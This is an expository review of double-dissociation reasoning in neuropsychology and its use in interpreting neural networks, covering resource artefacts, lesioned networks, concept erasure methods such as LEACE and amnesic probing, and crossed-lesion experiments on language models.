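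The dual-route model explains both patients' reading problems. One route looks up the pronunciation of a whole word, and the other converts letters to sounds by rule. Damage to the lookup route would leave a patient like KT dependent on the rules, and patients with this disorder do tend to pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "mint". Damage to the rule route would leave a patient like WB able to read only familiar words.

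Other designs could produce the same scores. Bullinaria points out that the components might work one after the other instead of side by side. The separate components also need not be large or important. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, note that short-term and long-term memory could share a huge number of modules and each have just one of their own, and HM and KF would still form a double dissociation.

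### One resource and two crossing curves

Some apparent double dissociations don't require even that much separation. Suppose that two tasks depend on a single resource $r$, such as the share of a system's units that still work. Task 1 withstands mild damage and then collapses, while task 2 declines steadily:

$$p_1(r) = \frac{r^2}{r^2 + (1-r)^2}, \qquad p_2(r) = r$$

Patient A has 0.8 of the resource left and patient B has 0.3. Their scores are:

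| | Resource left | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.8 | 94% | 80% |
| Patient B | 0.3 | 16% | 30% |

Two patients can appear to show a double dissociation when one has more damage than the other to the same system. Shallice called such cases resource artefacts. For example, patient A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B, who has more damage, does better on task 2 than on task 1. One can detect the artefact by comparing the patients on each task, because A does better than B on both.

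In the strong form of double dissociation, A beats B on task 1 and B beats A on task 2. A single resource cannot produce this pattern if having more of it never lowers performance on either task. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose A beats B on task 1, so that $p_1(r_A) > p_1(r_B)$.
2. Then $r_A > r_B$, because if A had the same amount of the resource or less, A could not score higher.
3. Since $p_2$ never falls as the resource grows, $p_2(r_A) \ge p_2(r_B)$, so B cannot beat A on task 2.

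The shapes of the curves and the difficulty of the tests don't matter. Making task 2 easier could change which task a patient does better on, but not which patient does better on task 2.

KT was far better on non-words. If WB read irregular words about as well as real words in general, then WB was far better on irregular words, and the two patients pass this test. Patients can also pass without performing normally on either task. Bullinaria describes two patients with severe reading problems, CAV and PW. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words.

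Conversely, a normal score on the spared task is not enough. If A scores just inside the normal range on task 1 and B just outside it, they may differ by only a point or two, which could be chance. Davies therefore follows Shallice in requiring statistically significant differences between the patients on both tasks.

### Reversed association

The proof fails if increasing the underlying quantity helps one task and harms the other. For example, two lesions to a network that judges statements true or false might change only its cut-off for answering "true". Lesion A lowers the cut-off, so the network accepts more true statements but also more false ones. Lesion B raises it, so the network accepts fewer of both. The network then does better on true statements with lesion A and better on false statements with lesion B, although both lesions changed the same quantity.

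Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, show that a crossover between patients rules out a single process only if a change in that process moves performance on both tasks in the same direction. Davies describes a network built by Kello and colleagues that did not meet this condition. They varied a single setting that multiplied the inputs to the hidden units. The network did better on new items than on exceptions to the rule when the setting was low, and better on the exceptions when it was high.

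Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, propose a test that doesn't require knowing these directions. They look for a reversed association, which they define as any non-monotonic relation between performance on two tasks. In one comparison between conditions, both scores rise or fall together. In another, one score rises while the other falls. Three conditions are enough, and the undamaged system can be one of them:

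| Condition | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 95% | 95% |
| Lesion A | 90% | 60% |
| Lesion B | 60% | 90% |

Both scores are lower under lesion A than in the undamaged network, but going from lesion A to lesion B lowers one and raises the other. A single process that improves both tasks or harms both could produce only the first kind of change, and one that improves one task while harming the other could produce only the second. No single process can therefore explain the table, provided that each task depends on it monotonically. A shifted cut-off, for example, cannot explain it, because a cut-off that made the network worse on false statements would not also make it worse on true ones.

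Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, applies the same reasoning to brain imaging, where the two measurements are activity in two different regions. A crossover between the regions is again not enough to show that there are two modules, because activity might rise in one region and fall in the other as the output of a single module increases.

Even a reversed association does not show that the processes can vary independently, as Dunn and Kirsner had claimed. Kadlec and van Rooij give a counterexample in which performance on one task is the sum of two processes, $p_1 + p_2$, but the first process completely determines the second:

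$$p_2 = -p_1^2, \qquad p_1 + p_2 = p_1 - p_1^2$$

As $p_1$ increases from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.9, performance on one task rises from 0.16 to 0.25, then falls to 0.09. If performance on the other task depends only on $p_1$, it rises throughout, and the result is a reversed association. There are two processes, but nothing could change one without changing the other.

### Shared systems with small differences

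Even if a double dissociation rules out a single process, the two tasks could still share much of their processing. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater (2003) imagines trying to infer how digestion works from allergies alone. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts. The difference may lie in a few chemical processes late in digestion, so the allergies don't show that people have separate digestive systems for the two foods.

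The parts that differ don't have to serve only one task, either. Chater's other example is a javelin thrower and a shot-putter who both have blisters from practice. The javelin thrower's blisters make throwing the javelin painful but hardly affect putting the shot, and the shot-putter has the opposite problem. Both sports use the whole hand, but they put pressure on different parts of it. In the same way, both tasks could use the same two modules, with task 1 depending more on one and task 2 more on the other. Partial damage to each module would then produce a double dissociation in its strong form.

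### What lesion inference assumes

To infer the design of a normal mind from a patient's errors, researchers must make assumptions about what was there before the damage and what the damage did. Davies discusses three of these assumptions.

Inferring separate components from a double dissociation assumes that the system consists of components that are at least somewhat independent. Shallice's counterexample is a pair of patients with blind spots in different places. One sees normally at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other sees normally at 15 but not at 9. They form a perfect double dissociation, but the visual system processes both positions in one continuous map. If separate components are physically intermingled, almost any injury will damage all of them and no dissociation will appear, so the absence of a double dissociation is weak evidence that two tasks use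 all the same components.

Damage must only remove or weaken components, not create new ones. Max Coltheart, a leading defender of cognitive neuropsychology, calls this subtractivity. In *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023) discuss an objection associated with the neurologist Kurt Goldstein, that patients can partly regain lost abilities, which suggests that a wider network can take over. Bullinaria and Chater found that retraining damaged artificial networks could create, remove or even reverse a dissociation when the networks were very small, while larger networks recovered completely.

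A patient may also find another way to do a task using components that were there all along. This is compatible with subtractivity but can still mislead. Chater compares writing on a blackboard with picking fruit, both of which people normally do standing up and with the right hand. Someone who injures that hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write well with it. Someone who injures a leg can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. The double dissociation comes entirely from the available workarounds, even if both tasks normally use the hand and legs to the same degree.

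Finally, the patients must have had the same mental architecture before their injuries. Otherwise, differences in their symptoms may be due to differences between the people rather than the damage. For example, David Plaut and colleagues propose a model in which people can read irregular words through their meanings or directly from their spelling, and differ in how much they rely on each route. Damage to word meanings would seriously impair one person's reading of these words and leave another's intact. Coltheart considers this explanation circular, and it is hard to test because researchers rarely know how a patient read before the injury.

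### Double dissociations in artificial networks

Researchers could test the inference directly with artificial networks by building one without separate modules, damaging it and checking whether double dissociations appeared. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) reports one of the best-known attempts. The network learned to read 40 words by going from their letters to their meanings and then to their sounds. It represented meanings with 98 features, and concrete words had more of them than abstract words did.

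Direct connections from the letters produced a rough version of a word's meaning, which a loop through "clean-up" units then refined. Removing 20% of the direct connections severely impaired the reading of abstract words but had much less effect on concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections to the clean-up units impaired the reading of concrete words more than of abstract ones. Every connection helped process both kinds of word, but the loop was better at repairing concrete meanings because they have more features, so abstract words depended more on the direct connections being accurate.

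In very small networks, a double dissociation can come from just two connections. Bullinaria and Chater trained a network with 16 hidden units to copy strings of eight binary digits. There was one exception to this rule: if the first four digits were all ones or all zeros, the network had to flip the last three. They then removed individual connections between the inputs and the hidden units:

| Damage | Errors on rule items | Errors on exceptions |
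|---|---|---|
| One connection removed | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| A different connection removed | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| All weights scaled down or up together | 0.0% | 96.9% |

This is a strong double dissociation in a network that nobody had divided into modules. But Bullinaria and Chater doubted it would scale up, because individual connections had such a large influence on the output. In a longer study from 1995, which Bullinaria summarises, they found that these double dissociations disappeared in larger networks whose processing was spread over many units. Only a single dissociation remained, in which exceptions were more fragile than regular items.

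According to Bullinaria, network size matters because each output depends on a sum of contributions from hidden units. In a network with 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than the whole sum, with others cancelling them out, so removing one could change the output drastically. With 100 hidden units, few contributions were that large. Performance then declines gradually as units are removed, and the items the network has learned least securely fail first. These tend to be irregular, because training on one regular item helps the network learn others. In Bullinaria's reading network, for example, extra training on "dint" improved performance on "tint", while training on "pint" made it worse. He finds that avoiding the artefacts of small networks can take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires.

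Two published results seemed to contradict this account. In a network that Virginia Marchman trained to form past tenses, damage affected regular verbs more than irregular ones. But the network had seen irregular verbs up to 15 times as often, so Bullinaria attributes the result to frequency. He accepts Plaut's result but disputes the claim that it occurred without modules. In Plaut's network, the direct connections and the clean-up loop contribute unequally to the two kinds of word, and whether that makes them modules depends on the definition. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defines modules as innate, hard-wired and closed to most outside information, whereas Coltheart's definition includes none of these properties. Bullinaria suggests that researchers describe what their models do and avoid the word "module".

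However, he did obtain a crossover in a fully distributed network. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, and showed it the irregular items about 30 times as often. Light damage mostly affected regular items, and heavy damage mostly affected irregular ones. He could produce a double dissociation by combining different amounts of two kinds of damage, removing hidden units and removing connections. This took a careful balance between frequency and regularity, but natural languages may already have that balance, because rare irregular words tend to disappear or become regular, so the irregular words that survive are often common ones.

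### How many lesions someone tried

Even a rare effect will turn up if researchers examine enough damaged networks. Davies describes an experiment in which Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow trained one network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. They counted a task as spared if performance was at least 95% of its original level and as impaired if it was 50% or less. Regular verbs were spared and irregular verbs impaired in 126 copies, while the reverse happened in only one.

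That one copy completes a double dissociation, but the chance that two randomly chosen copies would form one is tiny:

$$2 \times \frac{126}{13{,}720} \times \frac{1}{13{,}720} \approx 1.3 \text{ in a million}$$

In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) describe such cases as the tails of a bell curve of network performance. A double dissociation found by picking the two most extreme of many lesions is therefore much less impressive than one between two lesions that the experimenter chose in advance.

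Plunkett and Bandelow point out that we should expect a single-route system to lose one kind of verb far more often than the other, as in the imbalance of 126 to 1, but have no particular reason to expect this from a system with a separate route for each kind. Counting how often each single dissociation occurs can therefore help to distinguish the two designs, even when both can produce a double dissociation.

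### Inference to the best explanation

Davies accepts that these networks show researchers cannot deduce separate modules from a double dissociation. He argues that neuropsychologists never relied on such a deduction. Like other scientists, they look for the best explanation of their evidence, and artificial networks have given them more explanations to compare.

Let $T_1$ be the theory that one route performs both tasks, $T_2$ the theory that each task has its own route, and $D$ the observation of a double dissociation. Bayes' theorem gives

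$$\frac{P(T_2\mid D)}{P(T_1\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid T_2)}{P(D\mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}$$

The double dissociation favours separate routes if it is more likely under $T_2$ than under $T_1$, even if it is possible under both. Plunkett and Bandelow's figure of 1.3 in a million estimates only how likely it is under $T_1$. To know how far the evidence favours $T_2$, someone would have to damage a two-route network in the same way and count how often the double dissociation appears.

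According to Bullinaria, damage to a single-route network can reproduce patient KT's difficulty with reading irregular words but not patient WB's inability to read non-words, so WB is the greater problem for single-route theories. Chater likewise argues that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence against a whole class of models if none of them can reproduce it. The main network model of reading now also has two routes, one of which goes through word meanings. But its direct route reads both irregular words and non-words, whereas the dual-route model assigns a separate route to each.

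Davies also uses Bayes' theorem to show why Teuber was right to care about where the damage was. He imagines a brain with only two locations and assigns illustrative probabilities. If a single route is spread across the whole brain, the probability of a double dissociation is 0.001. If there are two routes, there is an even chance that both are spread across the whole brain or that each has its own location. If both are spread out, the probability of a double dissociation is again 0.001. If each has its own location, the probability is 0.1 when the two patients have damage in different places and 0 when the damage is in the same place.

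If the damage is equally likely to be in the same place or in different places, a double dissociation is 25.5 times as probable with two routes as with one. If scans show that the damage is in different places, the ratio rises to 50.5. But if other evidence had already made a single route 100 times as likely as two, a single route would still be about four times as likely in the first case and about twice as likely in the second.

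The extra support from the scans depends on the routes being in the same places in both patients. If they were just as likely to have swapped places, the ratio would fall back to 25.5. Lesions in copies of one artificial network don't have this problem, because every copy has the same components in the same places.

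## Removing what the probe found

A lesion in an artificial network can be much narrower than a brain injury, because an experimenter can use a probe to target a single property in the activations. But removing the whole property and nothing else is hard.

### Encoded but idle

A network can encode a property that doesn't help with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help distinguish the three answers. They trained others on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed all the networks for tense. With one network design, the probe was 82.8% accurate on the network trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% accurate on the one trained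 on ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50% on both.

Much of this information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, but it still hardly depended on whether the network needed tense.

The past-tense data probably contained some errors, because the automatic tense labels matched those of a standard benchmark only 89% of the time. An artificial task avoided this problem. Networks judged whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and the researchers inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. With smaller activations, the probe was less accurate but the networks did the task equally well, so networks may keep information they don't need partly because they have spare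 capacity.

### Erasing one direction at a time

The standard way to erase a property uses probes repeatedly:

1. Fit a linear probe for the property and scale its weights to a vector $w$ of length 1.
2. Replace every activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w$$

3. Fit a new probe to the changed activations.
4. If the new probe beats chance, remove its direction as well. Continue until a fresh probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

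Step 2 removes the part of the activation that lies along $w$. Since $w$ has length 1, $w\cdot h' = w\cdot h - w\cdot h = 0$, so the old probe gives every activation the same score. Researchers call the whole procedure iterative nullspace projection. To test whether the network uses the property, they apply the same projections while the network runs and pass the result to the next layer.

One round of removal may not be enough to erase the information a probe found. Suppose true statements have the activation $(1,1)$ and false ones $(-1,-1)$, and the probe uses only the first number, so $w=(1,0)$. Removing $w$ leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The old probe no longer works, but a new one can use the second number to distinguish true statements from false ones perfectly. The network's performance may drop or stay the same, depending on which number its later layers use, but in both cases the activations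 still encode whether a statement is true.

If the probe had given both numbers equal weight, removing its direction would have erased truth in one step, because both kinds of statement would have ended up at $(0,0)$. With noisy data, a well-fitted probe relies more on the less noisy number. If the noise is normally distributed and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in the first number and 0.5 in the second, the best linear probe gives the first number four times the weight of the second. After the experimenter removes that direction, a refitted probe is still right 93% of the time. Removing the refitted probe's direction too takes every statement to $(0,0)$, which erases truth and anything else the two numbers encoded.

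### Erasing in one step

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the repeated rounds with a formula. It rests on a theorem that, under any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if every class has the same average activation. This is because a probe's average loss on a class is at least as large as its loss on the class's average activation. If the averages are the same, the probe does no worse by giving every activation the same answer. If they differ, a probe can always use the difference to reduce its cross-entropy.

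For two classes, let $\delta$ be the difference between their average activations, $\mu$ the overall average, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the activations vary together. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the formula becomes

$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

The fraction measures how far an activation leans towards one class, with the two numbers weighted four to one as before. The formula then moves the activation back along $\delta$, the line between the two averages. In the noisy example, a true statement at $(1.2, 0.6)$ moves to $(0.12, -0.48)$. Ordinary ablation moves activations along the probe's weights $w$ instead, which leaves part of the difference between the averages. The formula changes the activations less, in average squared distance, than any other linear edit that makes the averages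 equal.

The guarantee has limits even for linear scores. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative, as measured by AUROC, when both groups have the same average. For example, if three true statements score −1, −1 and 2 and three false ones all score 0, both groups average 0, but the false statement scores higher in two-thirds of the pairs, so the AUROC is 0.33 instead of 0.5. A nonlinear probe may find more information than a linear one.

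### Amnesic probing

The first systematic use of erasure to study what a language model relies on came from Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*. They erased six properties, one at a time, from the last layer of BERT, whose activations have 768 numbers. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the correct word. With the word visible in the input, it normally does so 94% of the time. Since removing any directions might do harm, their control removed equally many random ones. The accuracies, in percent, were:

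| Property erased | Probe accuracy before | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to parent word | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
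| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe can find but the model doesn't use. A probe found them with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, but erasing them did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of erasure (0.085, $p = 0.87$).

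That correlation is weak evidence by itself, because it covers only six properties and the number of directions removed ranges from 22 to 738. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance for a similar reason. Their conclusion that BERT needs grammatical relations is also weakly supported, because erasing these relations removed nearly the whole activation, and removing random directions reduced accuracy almost as much. In a harder version that hid the word from BERT, both kinds of removal reduced accuracy to 4.7%.

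A property can also be useful in one layer but not in a later one. When the word BERT had to predict was masked, erasing information about phrase boundaries from some of the middle layers made its predictions worse.

*LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech experiment with 18 tags. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360 directions, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. The closed-form method removed 17 directions. Iterative projection did the most damage at layer 6, whereas the closed-form method had little effect until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. Someone using only iterative projection could easily have picked the wrong layer as the one where part of speech matters most.

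### Refitting after ablation

Many experiments remove only the probe's own direction, without checking whether the property is still there. *Refit the Probe* tests this shortcut on small networks with 128-number activations. Each network learned to track whether a string so far contained an odd number of ones (parity), how a series of moves had rearranged three objects, or how deeply brackets were nested. Five architectures were each trained four times on each task, for a total of 60 networks. In 58 of them, a probe refitted after one direction was removed came within 0.02 of the accuracy before removal.

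In the bracket-tracking transformers, this ablation cost close to a third of the networks' task accuracy. On the other two tasks, losses were between 0% and 4.9%. It would be natural to conclude that the networks need bracket depth but not parity. Neither conclusion follows, because a probe could still read the property in both cases. (The near-zero losses are less secure than the refitting result, since an appendix gives a 32% loss for transformers on parity.)

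The paper then reports what happened when up to 100 directions were removed. Losses are given as a share of the accuracy above chance:

| Task and network | Directions removed | Loss after erasure | Loss after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, transformer | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 93% | 59% |
| Parity, transformer | 96 on average | 95% | 0.1% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 on average | 46% | 0% |
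| Rearrangement, transformer | 96 on average | 97% | 4% |

Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, updates a running state as it processes its input. On parity and rearrangement, nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture lost between 78% and 98%. Properties that had seemed unused therefore lay in directions the networks depended on.

That is still weaker than saying the networks needed the property to be readable in that layer. Many of the erasures reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance. One type of recurrent network lost 97% of its above-chance accuracy on parity, but a refitted probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy, so by the paper's own argument the loss can't show that the network needed parity to be readable. On parity and rearrangement, most of the erasures were in the last layer and the erased property was the answer to the task,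 so it would have been surprising if they had done no damage.

In one Mamba network, a newly trained linear probe for parity performed at chance after 23 directions were removed, yet the network still solved the task. It may have encoded parity in a nonlinear form that the probe couldn't detect.

The layer where the probe does best is also not necessarily the one where ablation does the most damage. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model fine-tuned on brackets, the probe was 98.8% accurate in the last layer, but removing its direction did the most damage four layers earlier, causing a drop of about 30 percentage points.

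### Separating the readout from the output

An experimenter can also trace a probe's score back to the parts of the network that produce it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, did this with transcoders, which approximate part of each layer's computation as a sum of a few features. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the probe's score and which to the network's top prediction for the next token. They then switched off the features that contributed only to the score or only to the prediction.

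In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, removing the probe-only features changed the top prediction in 0% of cases for all four concepts they tested. Removing the output-only features changed it in 100% of cases and left the probe's score close to where it started:

| Concept | Probe accuracy | Score before | Score without probe-only features | Score without output-only features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
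| Toxicity | 90.9% | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0.43 |
| Sentiment | 63.0% | −0.47 | 2.40 | −0.48 |
| Reasoning | 76.5% | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Truthfulness | 55.2% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Lowering a toxicity score therefore may not change the network's behaviour, and the behaviour can change without changing the score. This matters for anyone who uses a probe to check whether an intervention worked.

The truthfulness result in Llama doesn't support Palit and colleagues' conclusion that "knowing and saying" rely on separate circuits. The probe was barely better than chance, only about 11 features served it alone, and removing them didn't change its score. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the truthfulness probe was 88.2% accurate, and the separation was less clean. Removing probe-only features lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed 25% of top predictions.

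The selection of features also makes some separation likely from the start, because removing a feature that contributes to the probe but not noticeably to the top prediction should affect the probe more than the prediction. Many features contribute to both, and removing these shared features for toxicity in Llama changed 78% of predictions. The experiment didn't test removing the same number of random features, so general damage could explain some of the changed predictions. General damage can't easily explain the toxicity result, though, because there were more probe-only features (about 244) than output-only ones (about 203).

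The choice of behaviour to measure also matters. There is little reason for the next token after a statement such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo." to depend on whether the statement is true. A network could make that prediction without using truth and still use it when asked whether the statement is correct. Palit and colleagues call their result a double dissociation, but one of the two "tasks" is the experimenter's own probe score, so the result separates the probe's readout from the network's output, not two abilities of the network.

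### Incomplete removal and collateral damage

Erasure can fail by leaving some of the property behind. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech (12 tags) from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The later layers had made the property linearly readable again. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, suggest that BERT also encodes such properties nonlinearly, and note that the problem persists with a version of the method designed to remove some nonlinear information. Normal performance after an incomplete erasure therefore doesn't show that the network ignores the property.

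Erasure can also remove a property that is correlated with the target. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even in favourable conditions. They assume that one set of numbers in the activation separates the labels perfectly and that the correlated property occupies a different set. A standard linear probe will still use both sets if the correlated property helps with the items closest to the boundary, because this widens the margin between the classes.

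Suppose the first number in an activation encodes truth and the second encodes plausible wording. The truth probe has picked up some plausibility from its training data, so its direction is $w = (0.8, 0.6)$. Removing it changes the activations as follows:

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True, plausible wording | $(1, 1)$ | $(-0.12, 0.16)$ |
| True, implausible wording | $(1, -1)$ | $(0.84, -1.12)$ |
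| False, plausible wording | $(-1, 1)$ | $(-0.84, 1.12)$ |
| False, implausible wording | $(-1, -1)$ | $(0.12, -0.16)$ |

The second number originally depended only on wording. Now it is much closer to zero when truth and wording agree than when they conflict. A network that used only this number, and never truth, would become less reliable on statements where the two agree. The experimenter would see performance drop after "removing truth" and wrongly conclude that the network had relied on truth.

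Kumar and colleagues direct this criticism at amnesic probing. In their experiments, iterative projection removed more of the features needed for the main task as correlations grew stronger, until the classifier was guessing at random. Removing random directions doesn't detect the problem, because they are not especially likely to overlap with the correlated property. Closed-form erasure has the same problem. If true statements have more plausible wording on average, making the average representations of true and false statements equal also removes some information about plausibility. A better precaution is to fit the eraser to data in which the two properties are independent.

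In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of failure with separate "validation" probes. They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The verb should agree with the subject ("boy"), regardless of the grammatical number of the nearer noun ("keys"). They trained the validation probes on different data from the probes used for editing, and sampled it so that the two nouns' grammatical numbers were independent.

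When the aim is to remove the subject's number, completeness is

$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,d(\hat P, U)$$

where $k$ is the number of possible values, $\hat P$ is the validation probe's output after the edit, $U$ gives every value equal probability, and $d$ is the total variation distance between them. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8, then $d = 0.3$ and $c = 0.4$. A second score, $s$, measures how little the edit changes what a validation probe reports about the other noun. (Canby and colleagues call it selectivity, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure.) Their overall reliability score is the harmonic mean of the two:

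$$R = \frac{2cs}{c+s}$$

Making no edit gives $s = 1$ but $c = 0$, so $R = 0$. An edit with $c = 0.9$ and $s = 0.3$ gives $R = 0.45$.

No method was reliable in every layer, and more complete edits tended to disturb the other property more. In every layer, methods that remove a property did worse than counterfactual edits, which change its value, for example from singular to plural. Davies and colleagues developed a counterfactual edit that adjusts an activation in small steps until a probe, linear or nonlinear, predicts the new value. More reliable edits also changed BERT's behaviour more, which suggests that some weak effects in earlier studies came from poor erasure rather than from the model not using the property.

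These scores also depend on probes, and an edit designed to change one probe's predictions may partly change another's without changing the information the network itself uses. The study also covers only one task, with two binary properties. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reports a new editing method that beat three earlier ones on most tests.

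### Activations the network never sees

Even a complete and precise erasure may produce activations that never occurred in training, and the network's later layers may respond to them arbitrarily. Simple projection makes this worse because it sets the component along $w$ to zero, whatever its usual value. If the component is normally about 5 for true statements and 4 for false ones, zero is far outside the normal range. Closed-form erasure preserves the average, which is 4.5 if true and false statements are equally common, but few normal activations may have a component near that value either.

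*LEACE* shows how large this problem can be. In one experiment, erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA-7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method, which doesn't preserve the average or adjust for correlations between features, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Closed-form erasure also made two of the larger Pythia models worse than such a predictor, with losses of 3.57 and 3.20 against 2.66. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still use word frequencies, so some of this loss probably comes from other damage.

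Removing the same number of random directions is only a partial control, because a probe's directions often carry far more of the variation in the activations than random ones do. *Refit the Probe* therefore also compares single directions with random ones of similar variance. Removing any one of these random directions reduced the above-chance accuracy by at most 0.4% of its value. For larger erasures, the paper matches only the number of directions.

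If a network still succeeds after a thorough erasure, that is fairly good evidence that it didn't need the property in that form at that layer, since unfamiliar activations can't easily explain success. They can explain failure, but the kind of mistake the network makes can help to identify the cause. Elazar and colleagues found that when the word to be predicted was hidden, erasing 12-tag part of speech reduced BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "a" from 82% to 17%, and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%. On nouns it fell only from 43% to 34%. Removing random directions left determiners at 84% and conjunctions at 73%. After the part-of-speech erasure, BERT predicted words such as "rotate" and "say" in place of "and" and "of". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after it, as one would expect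 if it had lost information about which part of speech belonged there.

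## Crossed lesions in language models

Random ablations help show whether an erasure has just done general damage, but erasing a second property is a stricter comparison. If each erasure impairs only the behaviour that should depend on the property it targets, general damage can't explain the results.

### Two erasures and four outcomes

Suppose an experimenter claims that a truth probe has found something the network uses to evaluate statements. The obvious rival explanation is that the probe responds to plausible wording, so plausibility makes a good second property to test. The full experiment has four steps.

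1. Collect statements in which truth and plausible wording are independent. Use separate statements for fitting the erasers, fitting the probes and testing.
2. Choose a layer and fit one eraser for truth and one for wording, each removing the same number of directions.
3. Run the network intact, with each erasure, and with many random ablations of the same size.
4. In every condition, refit a probe for each property and give the network two tasks. In the truth task it says whether a statement is correct, and in the wording task it picks the more common of two phrasings.

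The probe scores show whether an erasure removed its target and left the other property readable, and the task scores show whether task performance depended on what was removed. The table gives invented accuracies, in percent, for three possible results. In each case the intact network scores 95 on both probes and 90 on both tasks.

| Case | Condition | Truth probe | Wording probe | Truth task | Wording task |
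|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True crossover | Random ablation | 94 | 94 | 88 | 88 |
| | Truth erased | 52 | 92 | 58 | 85 |
| | Wording erased | 93 | 51 | 86 | 60 |
| General damage | Random ablation | 81 | 82 | 64 | 63 |
| | Truth erased | 52 | 70 | 60 | 61 |
| | Wording erased | 71 | 51 | 62 | 60 |
| Resource artefact | Random ablation | 93 | 94 | 87 | 88 |
| | Truth erased | 52 | 74 | 55 | 65 |
| | Wording erased | 90 | 51 | 86 | 78 |

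When the damage is general, each erasure removes its target, but random ablation lowers task performance almost as much. An experimenter who looked only at the truth probe and the truth task would see both fail and might well conclude that the network had relied on truth.

The resource artefact is easier to mistake for a real result. After each erasure, the network did worse on the task that matched what was erased than on the other task. But erasing truth reduced performance on both tasks more than the other erasure did, just as one patient may do worse than another on both tasks after losing more of a shared resource.

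### Testing for a crossover

Let $y_{ij}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after erasing property $i$, with $T$ for truth and $W$ for wording. For each task, the experimenter compares the two erasures:

$$D_T = y_{WT} - y_{TT}, \qquad D_W = y_{TW} - y_{WW}$$

$D_T$ is how much more erasing truth reduces performance on the truth task than erasing wording does. $D_W$ is how much more erasing wording reduces performance on the wording task than erasing truth does. Their sum is the statistical interaction between erasure and task. A crossover requires both differences to be positive.

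| Case | $D_T$ | $D_W$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True crossover | 28 | 25 | 53 |
| General damage | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Resource artefact | 31 | −13 | 18 |

With 500 questions per task, each difference has a standard error of about 3 points. The interaction in the resource artefact would therefore be statistically significant, so a significant interaction isn't enough. The experimenter has to test $D_T$ and $D_W$ separately and find both significantly above zero. Each erasure should also harm its own task more than nearly all the random ablations do.

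A crossover also needs no common scale for the two tasks, because each difference compares two lesions on the same task. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes an experiment that disabled one component of a language model at a time and measured the damage to comprehension and production. The paper withdraws an index of which ability each component affected more, because the index depended on how the two scores were scaled.

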